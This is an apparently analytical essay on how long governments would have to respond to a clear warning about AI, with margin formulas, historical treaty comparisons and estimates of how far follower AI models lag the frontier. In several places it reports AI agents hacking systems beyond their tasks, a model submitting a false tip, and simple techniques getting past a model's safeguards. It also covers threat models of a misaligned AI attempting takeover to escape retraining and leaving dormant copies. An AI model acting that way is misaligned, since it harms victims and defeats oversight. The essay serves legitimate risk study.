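Months are the better unit for anything that must wait for people or physical processes, such as laws, treaties, new data centres and long training runs. A plan that combines research with regulation needs both enough months and enough safety work, because extra safety work can't make up for a missed vote. When it is unclear how much AI will speed up a task, planners should assume little or no speed-up until they have seen AI shorten the whole task, including the time spent checking its work.

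## How long is there between a clear warning and the point of no return, and is it enough?

A law takes months to pass however quickly AI can draft it, so legislators who plan to wait for a warning need to know how many months it would leave them. The response time is how long institutions need to recognise the warning, decide what to do and put it into effect. Subtracting it from the warning interval, which ends at the point of no return, gives the margin:

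margin = warning interval − (time to recognise + time to decide + time to act)

A positive margin is the time left before the point of no return when the response takes effect. If the margin is negative, even a good response comes too late.

Suppose a warning sign appears six months before the point of no return, and officials take three months to understand it. A regulator that already has the power to suspend a dangerous model then needs two weeks to decide to do so and two weeks to enforce the decision. Its response takes four months in total, which leaves a margin of two months. If the response requires a new law, the legislature needs nine months after those first three to pass it and three more to bring it into force. That takes 15 months in total, so the law takes effect nine months after the point of no return.

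If officials understood the sign in two weeks instead of three months, both responses would come two and a half months earlier. The regulator would have four and a half months to spare, but the law would still be six and a half months late.

The point of no return is hard to date, so nobody can know in advance how long after a clear warning it will come. Even a response that takes less time than the average interval may therefore be too late. If the interval is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, the average is six months, but a four-month response would come too late a third of the time. Cutting the response to six weeks would reduce that to one time in eight.

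### What makes a warning clear?

The start of the interval is uncertain too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users. The writer Gwern argued in response that people infer a "warning shot" rather than observe one. A warning shot does little harm by definition, so one person can call an event a near miss while another takes it as proof that the danger is overblown. A weak system's attempt at manipulation will often look clumsy or even funny. Its developer patches the visible fault, and people get used to such behaviour. After major industrial accidents, investigators often find that staff had ignored a string of earlier incidents because nothing bad had followed.

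A politician's promise to act on a clear warning means little until they say which observations would count as one. Naming the sign in advance also makes the time between the warning and the point of no return easier to measure, because it then starts when the sign appears. The time people take to accept what the sign means counts as part of the response time.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to expect ambiguity. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. A disaster mild enough to serve as a warning would probably come from a fairly weak system, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the danger was the terrorist and that they needed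 to build better AI for defence.

Even a deadly failure might be hard to recognise at first. If an AI managing intensive-care equipment killed thousands of patients in many hospitals by different means, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public might have stopped paying attention.

A framework proposed in 2026 by supporters of halting frontier AI development tries to predict which events would lead to effective action. It has eight criteria:

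- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen.
- **Timely:** it happens while people can still prevent the larger catastrophe.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** its effects arrive quickly enough that people do not gradually get used to them.
- **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
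- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development.
- **Response available:** advocates have a workable policy ready.

The framework has no grades for the last criterion, which depends more on preparation than on the event. Every kind of event in the framework has mixed grades on the other seven criteria.

| Event | What would help it work as a warning | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
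| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; people would want AI's help against it |
| AI in military command systems | Already under way | Secret and gradual; armies benefit from it |
| Armed robots in war or policing | Very visceral; armies already use some | Gradual; people may blame the police or the robot's maker; robots spare soldiers |
| Much better AI-written drone software | Could come early and alarm security officials | May look like normal progress; armies may want more |
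| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Likely, visceral and fairly easy to link to AI | Widely expected; people may respond by buying AI defences |

A severe pandemic could also use up the time it gave governments to act on the warning, if it overwhelmed them while AI development continued. The attention a cyberattack gets seems to depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on its technical sophistication. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but led to queues at petrol stations and White House involvement. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

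The framework's overall conclusion is that no warning may well lead to an appropriate response. This conclusion partly reflects what the framework's supporters want, since only hostility to AI development satisfies the backlash criterion. A cyberattack that led governments to require better testing, but not to restrain development, would fail that criterion even though it could make AI safer.

Several warning events might also succeed where one would not. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of meeting each of the seven graded criteria, independently of the others. It would have only a 21% chance of meeting all seven, but the chance that at least one of five such events would do so is 69%. This is too optimistic if people get used to the events, because the later ones would then be less sudden and surprising than the first.

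### Reasons to expect a better response

Other, more hopeful writers argued in 2026 that people may not need a disaster to take the danger seriously, just as governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Concern about AI has grown for years, especially quickly in 2026, and job losses could add to the political pressure. Politicians could often wait for a disaster before regulating other industries because their own lives were not at stake. If they understood that the first AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, they might treat it as they would the threat of war.

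A vivid demonstration or a realistic fictional scenario might change people's minds without anyone having to die, even if, as is commonly argued, most people are persuaded by something visceral and rarely by an abstract prediction.

Another reason to expect warnings is that companies replace their models often. A misaligned model that expects retraining to change its goals might attempt a takeover before it is strong enough to succeed. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one that hacks well but misjudges people could fail visibly. If so, some warnings are likely, though they may be ambiguous. People could influence how others interpret these warnings by agreeing beforehand on how they would respond.

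People who prepare for warnings can also be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence or even manufacture an incident. If they raise too many false alarms, the public may stop listening before a serious warning comes.

### How quickly did the world respond to earlier disasters?

A historical comparison of four disasters examined which conditions turn a warning into an international agreement. The cases were chosen because they are well documented, come up often in debates about AI governance, and had different results. The delays ranged from months to many years.

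| Warning | International response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty | About three years to the start of the reviews |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, April 1986 | Two binding conventions, on early notification and on assistance | Five months |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years after the first scientific warning; two years after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole |
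| COVID-19 pandemic | World Health Organization pandemic agreement, 2025 | More than five years after the outbreak began |

The comparison identifies five conditions that made an agreement more likely:

- An established institution could bring countries together and draft an agreement.
- People could tell what had caused the harm.
- The harm crossed borders.
- Governments' interests were aligned.
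- A workable solution was ready.

When the Chernobyl accident happened, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, staff who could draft treaties, and the trust of both Cold War blocs. Fallout crossed Europe, and its source was not in doubt. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan, so severity alone does not explain the response.

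The Montreal Protocol also depended on earlier work. The UN Environment Programme had created a forum for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years before coming to support it. Without this preparation, negotiations after the discovery of the ozone hole might have taken much longer.

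COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl, but governments disagreed about its origin and competed for vaccines. Negotiators took more than three years to complete the pandemic agreement, which has no direct enforcement authority and does not include the United States. If Anyone Builds It adds that governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. The site also gives an example of an excessive response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government because some officials already wanted to, although that government was largely unrelated to the attacks.

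Four well-known cases cannot show how often warnings fail, especially since people tend to forget warnings that led to nothing. Some of the conditions also overlap. Still, preparation plausibly shortens the response, because negotiators who already have a draft and a forum can skip several steps.

An international agreement to limit AI may take longer than the five months governments took to adopt two nuclear conventions after Chernobyl. Those conventions required governments to report nuclear accidents and help one another, but did not stop anyone from building reactors. An agreement to limit AI would require countries to give up something they think their rivals want. AI also has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its failures can be harder to trace than radioactive fallout.

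### Could a clear warning fail to slow a race?

Even if everyone understood a warning, competitors might respond by racing as hard as before. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches this conclusion with a model of two players deciding whether to deploy powerful AI first. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe would hurt both players equally:

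payoff from deploying first = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

payoff from coming second = −(1 − π)*D*

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, *V* is the value of winning, *D* is each player's loss in a catastrophe and *I* is the cost of deployment. The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. The advantage of deploying first is π*V* − *I*, which does not depend on *D*.

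Suppose π is 50%, *V* and *D* are both 100, and *I* is 10. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −10, and coming second has one of −50. If a warning persuades both players that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, the payoffs fall to −60 and −100, but deploying first is still better by 40.

A warning can make the race worse if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If each estimates a 60% chance of safety for itself and 40% for the rival, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 90 after the warning. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more each player wants to keep the decision away from a rival it considers less careful.

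These results assume that both players maximise their average payoff and that coming second is worth almost nothing even if the AI is safe. The most important assumption is that a player that holds back expects the other to deploy anyway, so holding back does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. If both could reliably hold back and each receive a payoff of zero, they would prefer that to deploying first at −10. Tan contrasts the model with an earlier one from the research organisation RAND, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Cooperation can be stable in that model if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first.

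The effect of a warning also depends on what people learn from it. Tan assumes that it raises their estimate of *D*, but it might lower their estimate of π. If the players in the example concluded that their AI had only a 5% chance of being safe, the advantage of going first would fall to −5, because they would no longer expect to win anything useful. Evidence that an alignment method does not work could therefore slow a race even when evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than expected does not.

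Tan thinks a warning would also work if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require the first deployer to set aside money that it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the original example, an expected penalty of 50 would make going first 10 worse than coming second. Sharing the benefits of safe AI would also weaken the incentive to race. The warning would have to come early enough for governments to agree on either measure.

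### How long did it take to recognise incidents in 2026?

Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to measure part of the response time. The best documented began on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament:

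| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows about the breach | 92 |

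OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent evaluation and training runs, then took another four weeks to notify the agency. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. If a warning interval lasted six months, the 92 days would use up half of it before the prime minister's office knew about the incident.

The delay did little harm in this case. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), acting Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor because the agent had accessed aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He still called the reporting delay unacceptable, and the government set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal and whether existing laws were adequate.

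Anthropic took almost as long to tell the Philadelphia police about an incident involving their website for unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a form on the site saying it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

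OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice for a week, by which time others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. In another incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

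The delays in these cases had different causes, so they need different remedies. Better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, a duty to notify victims the following 29 days, and a direct contact in government the last nine. A more destructive attack would probably have got attention sooner, because its victims would have noticed. But an AI that was hiding its behaviour would try to avoid obvious damage. These figures also include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

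### Do reporting laws make warnings arrive sooner?

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws with European and Chinese rules. California's SB 53 sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

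The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that California allows 15 days for other critical incidents, and that the New York law and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027. The governors of California and New York signed their laws in September and December 2025, respectively. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law was signed in July 2026.

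| Law | Signed | In force | Wait after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About three months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | About five months |

These waits do not include the time needed to write and pass the laws. Some duties also start later. For example, Illinois will not require independent audits of large developers until 2028.

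Reporting deadlines would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed the agency. A 15-day deadline would have saved 14 days. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The state laws might not have covered this breach, since it caused no serious harm. They also require companies to report to the state rather than to the victim.

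### How much faster are emergency powers than legislation?

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal authority. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, dates OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to 21 July. Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice for businesses and government on the risks of AI agents. The agency needed no new law to publish the advice, but the advice did not restrict what OpenAI could do.

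Governments can also take stronger action quickly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later. An order like this needs no vote in Congress, so the government can decide and act in days rather than months.

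Emergency powers can therefore take effect before the point of no return when legislation can't, but officials can use them only for purposes that existing law allows, and courts or later officials may reverse them. Withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop its developer from using it internally or training a more dangerous successor. Officials acting in a hurry may also misread a warning, or use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike. A good emergency order can give legislators time to pass lasting and fairer rules.

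International rules usually take much longer. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. At that pace, even a warning interval of ten years would be too short. The response to Chernobyl shows that governments can move faster after a shock, but only if they already agree on most of what they want.

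A rough calculation suggests the margin may now be tight. Suppose the Medicare breach of June 2026 was a clear warning and the point of no return comes at the end of 2027. That would leave about 18 months between them, of which nearly six had passed by early December 2026. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for introducing a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. If the government introduced a bill in mid-2027, parliament took six months to pass it and the law came into force three months later, it would be about three months late.

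The date could be wrong by many years, and an Australian law could not by itself control an American developer. But the calculation shows that the choice of warning matters. If governments decided the incidents of 2026 were too minor to count and waited for a clearer one in mid-2027, they would have about six months to complete the same nine-month process.

### Preparing a response before the warning

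Institutions can shorten their response time by making some decisions in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. The plan distinguishes accidental loss of control from deliberate resistance by an AI.

Many AI systems might cause an accident by interacting too quickly for people to supervise, for example by competing for energy or money until they exhaust the supply. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that act at a preset limit without waiting for a human decision, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. A company could install a switch that isolates its agents if they exceed a limit, and a government could prepare to disconnect part of a national network.

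An AI working against people may adapt to a fixed response, so officials need a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. They might start by isolating particular systems, then cut off networks or data centres, and in the most extreme case shut down power supplies. Even a contained AI may have left dormant copies on other machines. Officials would have to remove these before restoring normal service, or the incident could start again.

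Automatic switches save decision time at the price of false alarms. If there are *f* false alarms a year and each costs *c*, a switch is worth having when:

*f* × *c* < *q* × *H*

Here *q* is the yearly chance of a real incident that the switch would stop, and *H* is the harm it would prevent. Suppose a switch causes ten false alarms a year at $5 million each, and has a 1% chance each year of preventing $10 billion in damage. Its false alarms cost $50 million a year, and it prevents an average of $100 million in damage a year. A switch that shut down a national power grid would need a far more reliable trigger, since a single false alarm could kill people.

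Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would reduce the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that they would also make leaders more willing to authorise one. If so, stockpiles could shorten the response time even if nobody works faster. But a quick shutdown is of little use if nobody knows when to start it, and the plan deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 of the 92 days to find and document the breach.

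China has added AI to its general emergency system. According to Zhang and colleagues, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law divides emergency work into four phases, which are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Officials can therefore start from an existing chain of responsibility when an incident occurs.

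Zhang and colleagues still consider measures to prevent an AI catastrophe underdeveloped, because most Chinese rules concern harmful content and ordinary security. They recommend requiring developers to commit to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a specified dangerous ability. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, already does something similar. Its "yellow line" triggers extra protection and oversight, and its "red line" can lead to limits on development or release. With such commitments, developers decide how to respond before a warning arrives, but they still have to run the right tests and act on the results.

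The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could shorten an international response, just as prepared solutions helped the ozone negotiations. Governments that wanted to halt dangerous development would already have a draft to work from. But drafting is often the quick part, and a text does not give countries a reason to trust one another. Regular meetings, shared technical standards and practice exercises might save more time than a better draft.

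### Would slow adoption leave institutions enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society will have much more time than these calculations imply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI's effects will probably unfold over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. Researchers develop a method, then companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt these and change how they work. Each step has its own limits on its speed. Factory owners took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff.

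Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially slow to trust AI with dangerous tasks, because errors there can do serious harm and regulators require evidence of safety. They also expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be commercially useful. If they are right, people will see problems in limited uses before AI has much power, and institutions can adapt as they did to earlier technologies. They recommend making society more resilient and warn that drastic limits on AI could concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

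Some AI products have spread much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a product from reorganising work around it, so fast sign-ups do not refute their argument. Their argument gives good reason to expect long warning intervals for dangers that arise only after wide adoption, such as a society becoming unable to function without AI.

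Other dangers may not need wide adoption. Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to come before economic growth speeds up, and his argument applies here because a single expensive system might be enough to cause it. A developer can also immediately use a new model in its own research, without waiting for customers to reorganise their businesses. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is evidence that this can have large effects inside one company.

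The incidents of 2026 also affected organisations that had not adopted the AI responsible. The agents reached them through the internet, so slow adoption did not protect them. Services Australia had not given an OpenAI agent access to its portal, and the Philadelphia police had not asked Claude for help with murder cases. Information Age describes the Medicare agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that one of the models that accessed Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

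Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the harm was small, partly because ordinary defences worked. A spam filter stopped the false tip, for instance. One can therefore take these incidents seriously and still accept their case for resilience. But if the most dangerous systems are ones that developers have not yet released, the pace of adoption is a poor guide to how long the warning interval will be. Governments would need to know what is happening inside the leading companies and have the power to act on it before the systems reach the public.

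## How large is the frontier's lead over its followers?

Once one company builds a dangerous system, others will usually be able to build something similar later. The lead is how long this takes. It limits how long a government has only one such company to deal with, and how long that company could slow down without being overtaken.

### Lag and gap

News reports often describe a lead by a difference in test scores, which is a separate quantity. Let *F*(*t*) be the capability of the frontier at time *t* and *G*(*t*) the capability of a follower. The follower's lag, *L*, satisfies:

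*G*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − *L*)

The gap at time *t* is *F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score earlier, so GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the gap was nine points.

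This kind of lag is measured backwards, from a follower's model to the older frontier model it equals. Planning ahead requires an estimate of when the follower will reach 60, which may take more or less than 3.4 months.

The two quantities are related by the pace of research. If we count the gap in years of progress at today's pace, then:

gap = lag in years × speed of research compared with today

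| Lag | Gap at today's pace | Gap at 10 times the pace | Gap at 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month of progress | 10 months | 8 years |
| 4 months | 4 months of progress | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| 6 months | 6 months of progress | 5 years | 50 years |

A six-month lag is therefore worth half a year of progress now, but five years of progress if research runs ten times faster.

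The calculation assumes that the lag stays the same while research accelerates, but whether it does depends on how followers get faster. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its own AI makes its research ten times faster, and the follower speeds up only when it reaches the same level. That takes the follower six months, and the leader makes five years of progress in the meantime. Both then move at the same pace, and the lag is still six months. If the leader instead sells its AI and both companies become ten times faster on the same day, the follower covers the half-year of progress between them in 18 days.

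### Could a lead give one project decisive power?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that a single project or AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The idea fits a very fast takeoff best. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest follower is a month behind, the leader will have superintelligence before the follower's takeoff begins. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) argued that an AI could gain such an advantage without a sudden leap in intelligence.

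*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) imagines a gradual takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but is 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought that a technological lead of about 30 years had sometimes been enough for one country to dominate others, as if the Germany of 1939 had faced the armies of 1910. If technology advances 10 times as fast, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year one, and at 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months is. A project might plausibly have a lead that long even if nobody makes a sudden breakthrough.

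The leader could also lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries to itself. It could still use everything its rivals publish or sell, so it would have more to build on than any of them.

Kokotajlo also set out the opposing view, in which progress is spread among many projects and ideas pass between them through trade and theft. On this view, other projects are always only slightly less powerful than the leader, and they can form a coalition against it. *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a similar reply, that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back fairly effectively and would soon catch up.

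How much weight Kokotajlo's argument deserves depends mostly on whether leaks and copying speed up along with research. Suppose a secret normally takes a year to reach a rival. If research runs ten times faster and secrets still take a year to leak, the leader keeps each secret for ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. If AI hackers also steal secrets ten times faster, the leader keeps each one for about five weeks, or one year's worth of progress, as it does today. The argument does not hold if leaks speed up tenfold or more. A few months after publishing it, Kokotajlo concluded that one of its key arguments had an important flaw and wrote an improved version.

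A leader that sells its best AI helps its rivals do research, but it can also refuse to sell. The comparison with Germany's 1939 army has another weakness, because that army relied on industries and foreign supplies that did not exist in 1910. Similarly, better technology might be of little use to an AI project that depended on others for chips and electricity.

The argument is hard to apply to the present. A four-month lead would be worth 30 years of progress only if research ran 90 times faster than it does now, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the historical rate. But a project may need far less than a 30-year lead to gain a decisive advantage. A much smaller general lead could be enough if one ability, such as hacking, were sufficient to neutralise opponents.

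### How far apart are the leading companies?

Among the leading American companies, the lead is short and the leader often changes. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single scale, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Google overtook OpenAI for the highest score on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI regained it on 5 March. The margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it is unclear which company was ahead. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored about the same as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier.

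The frontier's lead was once larger than it is now. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, stayed at the top of the index longer than any other model.

In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Less than three weeks later, in the same newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, which put Google's model eight points behind the leader. One release had widened the gap, and Google could close it with a release of its own, so the eight-point gap is a poor guide to how many months Google would need to catch up.

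A company can also be much further ahead in one skill than in general. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month. But the order depended on the test. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% at turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, 71% to 66%, on a set of hacking puzzles.

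### How far behind are Chinese models?

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then one of China's best models, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 found a shorter lag of about six months. Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much the answer depends on the tests. One was the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

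| What the tests covered | American model that GLM-5.2 equalled | Lag | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, software, science and mathematics | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

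The longest lag comes from exercises such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats this lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall in one because it can't keep to a long plan.

On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, and some commentators concluded that the lead had almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, this view puts China's lag at a couple of weeks, rather than the usual estimate of six to eight months.

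Other tests did not support this. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. That was fewer months than before, thezvi added, "but the months are denser now". Because more progress happens in each month, a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability.

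The newest estimate of the lead is shorter again. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models.

### Open-weight models and consumer hardware

The leading Chinese models above are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The national lag and the open-weight lag are therefore nearly equal currently, but they could diverge. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

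Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag from the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model, meaning that the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. The average gap in scores was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

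An eight-point gap and a six-month lag imply that the frontier was advancing by about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a three-month lag, so open-weight models seem to have fallen slightly further behind on general ability.

AISI found the opposite trend in hacking. The open-weight models it tested through most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, while those of spring and summer 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. But all of the newer models were matching frontier models released before the large improvements of April 2026, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match those improvements too. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual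 reasoning about furniture assembly.

Defenders can use the frontier's lead time to repair software before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations at first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

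The last followers are people with a good computer at home. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. This estimate is more than a year old, so the lag may have changed. It still gives a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability would stay confined to data centres, where a provider or government could cut it off.

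### What distorts the figures?

All these estimates compare models that someone has released or allowed others to test. Companies may use a better model internally for months, and if they do, the real lead is different:

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If the leader waits two months to release a model and the follower releases immediately, a measured lag of four months is really six. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low for this reason. An outsider would need to know both delays to correct the estimate, and companies rarely publish them.

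Tests also become less informative as models improve. On three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, and so did nearly all the American models. Such tests can't show a lead because no model has much room left to score higher. A shrinking percentage gap may therefore mean only that the leader is near the top of the scale. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a fall from 9% to 6% between May and June, but these figures don't show how many months behind the Chinese models were. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one fixed set of tests for all models, since each test belongs to a particular era.

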